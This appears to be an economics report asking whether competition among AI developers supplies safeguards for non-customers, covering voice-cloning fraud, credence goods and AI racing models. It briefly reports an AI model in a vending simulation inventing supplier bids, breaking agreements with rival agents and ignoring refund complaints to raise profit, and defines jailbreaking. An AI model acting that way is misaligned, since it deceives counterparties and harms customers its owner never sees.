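# Can competitive markets supply AI that protects non-customers when buyers cannot observe it?

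## Who is harmed, and what buyers can see

Some of the harm from artificial intelligence (AI) falls on people who neither bought the system nor used it. Economists have long studied harm to outsiders, such as factory smoke, and more recently goods whose quality buyers cannot judge, such as car repairs. AI products can raise both problems at once. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete to sell AI models, and people who study the industry disagree about whether that competition leads developers to protect outsiders or to avoid the expense.

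A voice-cloning product uses a recording of someone speaking to produce new speech in the same voice, saying whatever the customer types. A podcaster can use it to fix a fluffed line without re-recording it. A fraudster can use it to ring someone's mother and ask for money in her child's voice. The developer can make the fraud harder by checking that the speaker agreed to the copy, but the check costs money to build and delays every honest customer. If the developer omits the check, the podcaster gets a slightly more convenient product, while the mother, who has never heard of the company, bears the loss from the fraud.

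Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tried products from six companies for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) and found that four lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked customers only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had a legal right to the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript asked customers to record themselves reading a consent statement, which Consumer Reports thought easy to get round. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, complained to federal and state regulators in July. It alleges that Speechify copies voices from a few seconds of audio with little more than a ticked box as proof of consent. Americans reported losing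 $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, but that sum covers impersonation by any means, so it does not show how much was lost to voice cloning.

### External harm

The English economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic definition of what economists call an externality in *The Economics of Welfare*. A person A, while serving a paying customer B, "incidentally also renders services or disservices to other persons", and nobody can charge those who gain or make A compensate those who lose. In the voice-cloning case, A is the developer, B is the customer, and the mother is one of the other persons. Her loss is a negative externality, or more plainly an external harm.

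Pigou excluded producers of the same kind of service as A from this definition and dealt with them separately. That exclusion is worth keeping, because hardly anyone thinks a developer with a better product should hold back to protect a rival from losing customers, even though the rival never agreed to that loss. Lost jobs are harder to classify. A voice actor who loses work because studios clone voices instead is worse off, and economists call this loss a pecuniary externality because it works through market prices. It usually comes with a matching gain to whoever now pays less, so it calls for different remedies from fraud or invasion of privacy, which are the clearer cases of external harm.

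AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as placing orders without a person approving each step, increase the number of people a sale can affect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the effects of one bad purchase order. It changes the supplier's books, a rival's revenue and, if the goods are safety-critical, the risk to workers, though none of them had any part in giving the agent the job. An agent may also repeat a mistake forty times before anyone looks, where a clerk would make it once. No one can make an actor pay for damage without first tracing the damage to that actor, which requires the agent's operator to keep records of what the agent decided and did.

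### What a buyer can judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers find out how good they are. The fit of a coat is a search quality, because a shopper can inspect it before paying. The taste of a wine is an experience quality, because the buyer learns it only by opening the bottle. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are expensive for a buyer to judge even after the purchase.

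The standard example is a mechanic who diagnoses a car that will not start, and then knows what it needs when the driver does not. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) lists what can go wrong. The mechanic may do too little, so that the car still fails (undertreatment). He may replace the whole engine when an adjustment would have been enough (overtreatment), or make the adjustment and charge for a new engine (overcharging). If the car runs again, the driver cannot tell overtreatment or overcharging from an honest repair. The same problem occurs in medicine. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This fits the idea that people who can judge a treatment get less unnecessary treatment, but it does not by itself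 prove that surgeons cheat, since doctors' families may differ from other patients in health or in willingness to have surgery.

In all of these stories the customer loses, and much of the practical advice depends on that. A driver who asks the mechanic to put the old part in the boot wants to avoid paying for nothing. A warranty works because the owner of a car that still will not start has every reason to bring it back. The podcaster has no such reason to look into a voice-cloning company's safeguards, and he would gain nothing for himself by reading a full account of them, even if it were one click away. Expertise protects the physician's family but not the victim here, because an AI engineer whose mother gets the call had no more say over the sale than anyone else.

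A second strand of research on credence goods comes closer to the AI case. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates it from the mechanic's strand. Its examples are organic food, dolphin-safe tuna, and electricity from low-emission plants. Customers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, since dolphin-safe tuna tastes the same as any other. However, someone who pays extra for that tuna already cares about dolphins, and whether AI buyers care about strangers in the same way is an empirical question.

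Whether a quality is "expensive to judge" also depends on the buyer's stake in the answer. A firm might pay a consultant a few thousand dollars to find out whether an AI product will lose the firm's data, but refuse to pay a tenth of that to find out whether the product will harm strangers. Buyers therefore don't see some qualities they could check at modest cost, because they have no stake in the answer.

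Two distinctions are now in play, who bears the harm and whether the buyer can check for it, and they cut across each other.

| | The buyer can check | The buyer cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm falls on the buyer** | A phone assistant rings the owner's boss at 11 p.m. instead of his brother | A system with a good accuracy score fails on cases unlike those in its tests |
| **Harm falls on others** | A voice-cloning product asks for nothing but a ticked box | A price-monitoring agent slows another company's service for strangers |

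The owner of the phone assistant finds out at once, but a buyer misled by an accuracy score may take much longer. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) models a market in which some poor systems sell at the same price as good ones and match them on measured accuracy, but generalise worse because of the data behind them. The model is a variant of George Akerlof's argument about used cars. In this model, the losses fall on buyers of the poor systems, who would pay to avoid them if they knew how.

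On the bottom row, the voice-cloning customer can see on first use whether there is a consent step, but not whether the company looks for fraud on its other accounts or could trace a cloned voice to whoever made it. One product can therefore belong in both bottom cells, depending on the safeguard. The price-monitoring agent is an illustration from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people who run them. Its well-meaning operator has misconfigured it, so it sends millions of queries an hour to another company's data service. That company sees the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it, so it has nobody to complain to. The operator sees prices arriving on time and no sign of trouble.

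This report is about the bottom-right cell, harm to others that the buyer cannot check for. The two usual pressures on a seller are absent there by default, because the buyer does not suffer the harm and would not find it by inspecting the product.

### Whose goals the system serves

AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to, but much of the literature doesn't specify which people. Korinek and Balwit (2022) draw the same divide in *Aligned with Whom?*, using two terms. A system has direct alignment when it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on anyone else, and social alignment when its goals take account of the welfare of everyone it affects.

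Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation model, the software that chooses which posts people see, to maximise engagement on a social network. He finds that it has sharply increased political polarisation, and he does not change course. They class this as a failure of social alignment, since the system did exactly what Mark set it to do. In a second version, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, which makes it a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and its effects are the same in both versions, and only Mark's attitude to the polarisation differs. Korinek and Balwit point out that direct alignment takes account of other people only as far as the operator is altruistic, so a market that sells direct alignment will protect non-customers about as well as its customers want it to.

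Using a product also tells a buyer a good deal about its direct alignment, at least on everyday tasks, because he notices when it does not do what he asked. It tells him far less about social alignment. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a 2026 test in which the company Andon Labs had leading models run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, with orders to make more money than the others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182, but it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. No real customer lost anything. But an owner who looked only at the balance would have been delighted, and would have had to read the logs to learn at whose expense the money was made.

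Serving the user does not have to cause this harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures how much an assistant that helps one person reduces a bystander's ability to achieve their own goals. With the simulated space's physical layout held fixed, the rate of harm varied dramatically with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. If this carries over to commercial products, the amount of harm to strangers depends heavily on design choices that developers make and buyers never see.

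Social alignment poses its own difficulty because people disagree about some outcomes. Korinek and Balwit ask AI systems to respect the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that saving lives is good. They do not ask for a complete ranking of outcomes, because no voting rule can be relied on to produce one. They also accept some external harm, since a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may be worth having. The protection at issue is therefore the amount society would choose after weighing the benefits and drawbacks, which may well be less than the maximum.

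Korinek and Balwit treat everyone who creates, runs and controls a system as a single "operator". That is too coarse for a question about markets, because the company that sells the system and the customer who uses it want different things. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Google DeepMind, distinguishes the assistant, its user, its developer and society. It calls a system misaligned if the system disproportionately favours one of these parties at another's expense. The voice cloner without a consent check favours both its user and its developer over society, because it is quick and convenient to use and cheap to run. On the same account, a system that restricts its user too much for the sake of a collective goal is also misaligned, so a developer cannot align a system simply by making it refuse more requests.

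Gabriel and colleagues expect commercial pressure to favour users, because developers have an incentive to build a product that users like. They infer from this incentive a risk that users will come before non-users, especially where the harm is spread thinly over many people. They also allow that a well-aligned system could still fail as a business.

### Who buys, and how much they can inspect

Individuals, firms and governments all buy AI, but they differ in how much of its behavior they can observe. An individual subscriber sees the answers to his own questions. A firm can also run trials before signing, read the logs of its own agents and question the developer. But what it learns concerns its own use, and it usually accesses the model over the internet without having a copy. Even a buyer who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, cannot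 tell from those parameters how it will treat non-customers. He has to run tests and guess how the model will behave in cases he didn't test. A government can write testing rights into a contract and, unlike other buyers, into law. It is also accountable, at least in principle, to many of the people a system might harm, though not to those abroad.

The buyer and user of an AI product are often different people, which makes the product harder to inspect. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes businesses that build products on Claude from the people who use those products. The businesses often do not monitor conversations live, and the users may not be able to see the businesses' instructions. Anthropic also wants Claude to look out for people it is not working for. For instance, when Claude negotiates on someone's behalf,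 it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Any buyer can read that promise, but almost none can check whether the model keeps it across millions of other customers' conversations.

### Four positions

Some argue that competition undersupplies protection because safeguards add a cost that customers will not cover and rivals can avoid. Others argue that competition can supply it, since some buyers care about strangers and many more worry about their own reputation or a lawsuit. A third view is that better information is enough, because buyers would reward careful developers if they had honest safety ratings or mandatory disclosures. A fourth is that developers must be made to pay for the harm or comply with binding rules, because buyers who lose nothing from it have little reason to act even on perfect information.

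## The case that competition undersupplies protection

Take two developers who sell the same AI product at cost. One of them is thinking of adding a safeguard, such as the consent check on voice cloning. It would cost c dollars a month per customer. The customer himself gains b dollars from it, perhaps because it also makes his own voice harder to steal, and strangers avoid h dollars of harm. If everyone's dollars count equally, the safeguard is worth having when

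b + h ≥ c

The developer has to get the c dollars back from customers, who can otherwise go to the rival and pay c less. Let s be the weight a buyer gives to a stranger's dollar compared with his own, so that s is 0 if he ignores strangers and 1 if he cares about them as much as about himself. A buyer who fully understood the safeguard would pay b + s·h for it. But he may not understand it, or may not believe that the developer built it. Let λ (lambda) be the share of its value that he can recognise, again between 0 and 1. The safeguard then sells only if

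λ(b + s·h) ≥ c

The two conditions are the same when λ and s both equal 1. If either is lower, competition can eliminate safeguards that are well worth their cost, either because buyers care too little about strangers or because they can't tell what they are getting.

Suppose the safeguard costs $4, saves the buyer $1 and saves strangers $20. Its total benefit of $21 far exceeds its cost, so society is better off with it. Buyers who recognise its full value but ignore strangers (λ = 1, s = 0) will pay only $1, so the developer leaves it out. If they give strangers a fifth of the weight they give themselves (λ = 1, s = 0.2), they will pay 1 + 4 = $5, and the developer includes it. If they care about strangers just as much but recognise only half of the safeguard's value (λ = 0.5, s = 0.2), they will pay only $2.50, and the developer leaves it out again.

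If buyers recognise the full value of this safeguard, they will pay for it as long as they give benefits to strangers a weight of at least 0.15. If they recognise only half the value, the weight has to reach 0.35, and if they recognise less than about a fifth, even perfect altruists won't cover the cost. The formula also favours the market in one respect, because it applies the same λ to both benefits, although buyers can usually judge their own benefit more easily than the benefit to strangers.

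Certification could raise λ, and liability could make the developer pay for part of h, but a market has neither by default.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of sellers. A monopolist who added the safeguard would also pay c and could raise the price by only λ(b + s·h). So the inequality explains why a market undersupplies protection, but not yet why more competition would make the undersupply worse.

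### Hidden quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof described how buyers' ignorance can drive good products out of a market. In a dollar version of his example, owners value their used cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and a buyer would value any given car at 50% more than its owner does. Every car should therefore be sold, but buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average value falls again. The same problem arises at any price above zero, so no cars are sold.

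A careful AI developer might charge $4 more for a safeguard, while a careless rival promises the same safeguard at no extra charge. Buyers who would pay for a real safeguard cannot tell which promise is true, so they discount both, and the careful developer has to drop the safeguard or lose the sale. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot evaluate. It adds that neural networks are notoriously hard to explain even to specialists, and that buyers who can't assess a system's risk can't adjust what they pay for it.

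Akerlof's buyers are suspicious because they will be stuck with the car if it is bad. An AI buyer who gives strangers no weight has no reason to ask whether a developer's promise to protect them is true. Hidden quality therefore reduces demand for protection only among buyers who do care about strangers, and they are the only buyers from whom the careful developer could have earned its $4.

### Insecure cameras

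Internet-connected devices have already had both problems at once. In the autumn of 2016, attackers used malware called Mirai to take over several hundred thousand cameras, video recorders and home routers. Mirai got in by trying about sixty factory-set username and password combinations, which most owners had never changed. The attackers then used the devices to flood targets with traffic, knocking the security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline in September. On 21 October they hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and for parts of that day many Americans and Europeans couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix or Reddit.

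That autumn, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier argued in essays and in testimony to the US Congress that the market could not fix this, because the owners had never heard of Krebs and their cheap cameras still worked, while the manufacturers had moved on to selling newer models. He compared the insecurity to pollution.

In terms of the inequality, the owner gained almost nothing from a better password (b near zero), gave no thought to an unknown website (s near zero), and could not have noticed the difference, because a hijacked camera still shows the driveway (λ near zero). A different password for each camera costs very little, but manufacturers still left it out.

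Many of these manufacturers had no recognisable brand, so they are a poor comparison for OpenAI or Google. Reputation did have some effect once the press could name a company. Hangzhou Xiongmai, a Chinese company whose components were in many of the devices, announced a recall of some products after the Dyn attack, but the attack had already harmed non-customers.

### Sellers with a conscience

A developer might pay part of the safeguard's cost itself. In the example where buyers offer $2.50 towards a cost of $4, a developer that makes $10 a month from each customer could easily pay the remaining $1.50. But competition can reduce the earnings that would cover it.

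Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumes that business owners value ethical conduct and spend more on it as they get richer. If one firm cuts costs by hiring children, it can lower its price. Competitors then cut their prices too, and their profits fall. Their owners, now poorer, are less willing to pay for adult labour, so the practice spreads without anyone becoming greedier. Where competition has eliminated profits, an owner who still refuses to hire children goes bankrupt.

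Shleifer doubts that customers will keep ethical firms in business. Opinion may turn against child labour eventually, but "in the short run people want cheaper shoes", and a subcontractor that refuses to hire children can't survive until then. Protest works better on a company like Nike, because its famous name earns it profits above the competitive level, which it can spend on good behaviour. Shleifer is still optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethics, through both private choice and government enforcement, though this takes decades.

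In *The Morality of Markets* (2023), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole dispute the central step. In their model, suppliers choose both a price and how ethically to behave, and customers may prefer the less ethical product. Fiercer competition makes a supplier lose more customers by behaving ethically, but it also squeezes margins, so each lost customer costs the supplier less. Suppose behaving ethically drives away ten customers who each bring in $10 in profit. If tougher competition doubles the number who leave and halves the margin, the supplier still loses $100. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that these effects cancel exactly if prices can move freely, the cost of behaving well rises in proportion to output, and suppliers weigh the harm they do by how much they sell.

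Dewatripont and Tirole seriously correct Shleifer by showing that more competition need not reduce ethical behaviour, but this does not remove the inequality, because they do not show that there was enough ethical behaviour to begin with. Their result also has exceptions that look relevant to AI. It fails when prices are rigid, and many chatbots are free, so rivals compete mainly on what the product does and how little it gets in the user's way. It also fails for very ethical suppliers whose standards would make them lose money. Those suppliers end up copying less ethical rivals, and Dewatripont and Tirole suggest sheltering them from competition with for-profit firms. A developer that was founded to be unusually careful and is short of cash would be in that position.

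### The least careful seller

The inequality treats all buyers as one average buyer, but real buyers differ. An average weight of 0.2 on strangers could mean that every buyer gives them 0.2, or that one buyer in five gives them full weight and the rest give them none. In the second case, the fifth who care would pay up to $21 for the safeguard in the full-information example, and the rest would pay up to $1. A careful developer can then earn a decent profit from that fifth of the market.

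How much one careful developer protects strangers depends on where the harm comes from. If every sale does a little harm, as with a factory's smoke, a careful developer with a fifth of the market prevents about a fifth of the harm. If the harm comes from a few customers who seek out a tool for causing it, the careful developer may prevent almost none. Most of the voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested lacked basic safeguards, and a fraudster needs only one such company. Fraudsters also prefer products without safeguards, much as drivers want their cars to pass a smog test whatever the cars emit.

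The caring buyer may notice this and wonder what his $4 achieves. A seller can similarly reason that if he refuses a trade, someone else will make it, which Dewatripont and Tirole call the "replacement logic." For harm of this kind the excuse is often true, so it weakens the resolve of the people who sustain a niche for careful AI.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models the extreme case where the least restrained developer alone determines the danger to everyone. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, which helps its developer win a contest for a prize, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits all the developers. A developer that is more careful than the loosest one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all of them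 choose the same restrictions. Whether a given level of restriction can last depends only on the preferences of the most reckless developer. If a small technical lead nearly decides who wins, they all abandon restraint completely, even if they all value the prize far less than they fear the catastrophe.

### Racing to be first

In Polborn's model, developers compete for a prize and have no customers. This kind of competition differs from the one in the inequality, and economists have recently studied it in some detail.

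Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, being first is enormously valuable, but an unsafe AGI may kill everyone. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers that risk but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

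There is also a critical number of firms above which they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Richer firms always reach AGI sooner, but they spend enough on safety to lower the risk only when the number of firms is below that threshold.

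Polborn's earlier model reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. Recklessness is highest with two rivals and falls with each additional one, provided the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. The gain from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, which is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 3/16 for four. It falls because a small edge is less likely to decide the winner in a bigger field. In the 2026 model, safety uses up resources that could have gone into speed, whereas in the earlier one restraint sacrifices only strength. So whether more developers mean more danger depends on what developers are assumed to give up for safety. Even in the earlier model, a single developer would choose more safety than competing developers would.

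In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much of AI labs' haste comes from the prize for winning and how much from each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning commercial leadership but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, but each lab weighs only its own loss.

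Gan takes the starting point from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this stretch takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, the stretch would take 69 months.

The common rule and the race differ in how much a month of delay must reduce the danger (the cumulative hazard, in Gan's terms) before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the reduction has to be only 0.25%, which just covers the cost of receiving the money a month later. A racing lab requires three times as much, 0.75%, because it counts only a third of the damage its speed does to the three labs. It requires another 7.5 percentage points because a month's delay gives rivals part of the prize. A racing lab therefore refuses any delay that reduces the danger by less than about 8.3%,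 which is 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

| In Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest and the labs' neglect of each other's losses both contribute to the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if it is done first, but 39% if the neglect is removed first. Neither figure is the true share because the two causes multiply each other, so Gan also reports the average of the two, 65%. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

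Much of this comes from the calibration. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. No contest strength can produce it if the starting risk is below about 12%, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the right number for this model should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

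Some of Gan's other results depend less on the exact split. If one lab alone slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and risk across the industry falls about a quarter as much as it would if every lab had to slow down. If every lab has to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs use some of the extra safety to go faster, and risk falls to 54%. Adding a common speed rule would bring risk down to 4%.

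The common rule is itself a low standard, because it maximises what the labs' owners get. It leaves out losses to everyone else and the benefits that consumers would have to wait for.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when firms release a product rather than how fast they develop it. Two firms each have a technology that may be unsafe. Each can launch now, or test privately for one period and launch later if the test finds no problem. The firm that launches first keeps more than half the market. The two technologies derive from similar models, so they tend to be either both safe or both unsafe.

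Suppose two firms can each launch a technology now or wait for a perfect test of its safety. A safe launch earns a monopolist 1, an unsafe one costs it 1 in liability, and the chance that a technology is unsafe is 55%. Launching now loses 0.10 on average, so the two firms would do best to agree to wait. But if an early launcher with a safe product keeps 80% of the market, and the technologies are certain to be either both safe or both unsafe, the head start is worth 0.135. This is more than the 0.10 loss, so each firm launches untested whatever the other does. If the two risks are unrelated, the head start is worth only about 0.06. The firms may then both wait, but either will launch if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

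They also find the opposite failure, in which firms launch too little. When private testing is poor and the firms' technologies are alike, a rival's launch is the best test of a firm's own product, so each firm may wait for the other to go first. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the market moves from launching too early to launching too little. When the danger is great enough, both firms wait, as they would have agreed to do.

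Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find limits to the race. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop their technology while safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can sustain a pattern of pausing together while their technology is only slightly ahead of safety and racing once it is far ahead. Constant racing is also possible when the risk is low, but not when it is high enough. Self-interest can therefore slow a race if the danger to the firms themselves is large enough, though Fudenberg and Koh find that cooperation is harder to sustain when firms can hide how capable their systems are.

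In all these models, the firms stand to lose from the disaster themselves, which gives them some reason to be careful, but a voice-cloning company loses nothing when a stranger's mother pays a fraudster. Gan also leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoffs, and Choi and colleagues set price competition aside in their main analysis. Well-informed, generous buyers would make the safeguard in the inequality profitable, but the labs in these models could still race for the prize. A speed limit on the labs would not protect the mother from fraud.

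The two kinds of competition are connected through the cost of a safeguard. If a consent check takes three months to build, c includes the engineers' wages plus whatever the company loses by launching three months late. Askell and colleagues made this point in 2019. They added that first movers don't always win, since later entrants can copy their research and learn from their mistakes, and that companies have less reason to cut corners where being first is worth little. People who repeat the argument often omit this caveat. Askell and colleagues described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

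### Who holds this view

The paper's three authors all worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they would like, and they classed harm to non-consumers as an externality that companies would neglect. They assumed that firms seek only profit in order to study a bad case, but said they did not believe this of real firms, whose employees had already shown that they cared.

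OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the milder claim that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risk.

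The models explain why companies complain about the incentives they act on. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition in 2018, and Askell and colleagues use the case to show why a company that would like to prevent misuse may still not find the safeguards worth their cost. A rule that binds every seller raises every seller's costs, so none loses customers by complying. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms' calls for industry-wide rules need not be public-minded, since shared limits also relieve the pressure on the firms.

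### Doesn't competition raise quality?

Competition usually makes products better, and often safer. Carmakers advertise crash protection, and parents pay extra for a safer pushchair. Askell and colleagues accept that buyers who can see how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, and that its maker also risks a damaged reputation, lawsuits and new regulation.

The inequality is consistent with all of this. If a safeguard saves the buyer $6 and costs $4, a well-informed buyer will pay for it even if he never thinks about strangers, and competition will push sellers to provide it as cheaply as they can. Strangers often benefit as a side effect. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Drivers want working brakes for their own sake, but those brakes also protect pedestrians. Similarly, an AI developer that stops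 its model from inventing facts because paying customers want accuracy will also protect some of the people those customers write about.

The case for undersupply concerns safeguards that do little for the buyer and a lot for other people. Competition gives buyers what they want, and sometimes they don't want much safety even for themselves. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, about 2% of its buyers took them. A consent check on voice cloning delays the buyer for someone else's benefit, so buyers would presumably want it even less.

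*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for the companies building the most advanced models. Work on safety is hard to separate from work on product quality, so fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many types of accident. But firms neglect research into rare catastrophes, which does little to improve their current products. The paper's evidence includes a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those stories fit the argument, but they don't show how much testing the same firms would have done without rivals.

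## The case that competition can supply protection

People who think competition can supply protection accept the inequality λ(b + s·h) ≥ c but dispute the numbers in the example, where a $4 safeguard saved strangers $20 and its buyer only $1. They think b is often much larger than $1, because buyers suffer from many of the same faults as strangers or are held responsible for them. They also argue that developers have reputations to lose, and that outsiders can inspect developers on behalf of buyers who care about strangers.

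### Safeguards that protect the buyer too

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore the limits its developer trained into it. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website does not want a prankster to jailbreak it and get bomb-making instructions that appear under the shop's logo. Training that makes the model harder to jailbreak protects the shop from that embarrassment, and it also protects anyone the bomb might have hurt. Such training is joint protection, like car brakes, which drivers want for their own safety and which also protect pedestrians.

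TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic*, a summary of a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, presents the commercial argument that safety research improves the product because customers don't want models that are easy to jailbreak or that make things up. The co-founders have an obvious interest in this being true, but even a critical essay, *Don't rely on a race to the top*, accepts part of the argument. It grants that customers get upset when models are unreliable and that developers then hurry to fix them, and it quotes a chief executive promising fixes on a Sunday, some for the same day. When one developer finds a fix, its rivals face pressure to match it.

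Suppose the $4 safeguard would save the shop $9 a month. If the shop recognises only half of that value and cares nothing for strangers, it will still pay up to $4.50, so the developer includes the safeguard. The shop also has a reason to check that the safeguard works, because a failure would harm the shop too. It might pay someone to try a few hundred jailbreaks before signing a contract. Joint protection can therefore raise λ as well as b.

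But the size of b depends on the buyer. A fraudster who subscribes to the same model wants to be able to jailbreak it, so for him b is negative. The shop's demand also protects the fraudster's targets if the developer sells everyone the same model, but not if it sells a less restricted version to customers who ask for one. Joint protection is most dependable against accidents and against misuse by people other than the buyer.

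Buyers' demand for protection also stops once they have enough for their own needs. A shop may be satisfied when pranksters can make its AI rude only once in ten thousand attempts, since an occasional rude conversation does it little harm. But if the same weakness lets someone obtain instructions for making a pathogen, one success in ten thousand could be far too many.

### Firms that answer for their AI

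A business that deploys AI can lose money when the AI harms somebody else. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline had denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. A firm that can be held liable for such errors has good reason to ask its supplier for a more reliable model.

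*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how far up the supply chain such demands would reach. In its setup, one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider loses nothing directly. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much further training to do on its own data, and finally decides how much to sell. More training makes accidents rarer, though each extra example helps less than the one before.

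Competition leads the agencies to do more safety training than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, and some of those extra sales come from its rivals. The agency counts them as a gain, although for the industry they are only a transfer. In Tsoy's model, what an agency gains by cutting its own costs exceeds what the industry gains by a factor of

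(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

Here m is the number of agencies, and γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and a γ of 0.5, the factor is 7/3. For every $7 that a safer agency gains, its rivals lose $4, so the industry as a whole gains $3. If doubling the training halves the remaining accident costs, each chatbot gets about 53% more safety training than the agencies would choose if they coordinated.

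In this model, adding competitors can reduce safety. With the same numbers, going from two agencies to five reduces the training behind each chatbot by about 17%, because each agency sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents.

The provider's training improves every agency's chatbot, but the provider receives only part of the benefit because each agency negotiates its own fee and keeps some of the gain. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription and gets half of the gain in each negotiation. Suppose also that its training data suits the agencies' work so poorly that 10,000 of its examples are worth 100 of an agency's own. While the agencies are still adding training themselves, the provider then does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but they can't arrange this through separate negotiations.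 If the provider charges by use instead, it earns less from safety and does even less safety training.

Tsoy says only that the provider *may* underinvest. When competition in the industry is fierce and the provider does all the training, each agency will pay a lot for an advantage over the others, which can push the provider's training above the level that is best for the industry.

This argument covers only the costs that agencies bear. Lawsuits, fines and scandals turn part of h into b, and Tsoy's model describes how competition affects that part. The passenger in the Air Canada case was using the chatbot himself, so he knew who had misled him. But if a travel agency's chatbot helps a customer write a false complaint to get a refund from a hotel, the agency will probably never hear of it, and neither the agency nor the provider has a reason to train the chatbot to refuse. In Tsoy's model,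 even perfect training only brings the chatbot to the balance of safety and usefulness that costs the agency least.

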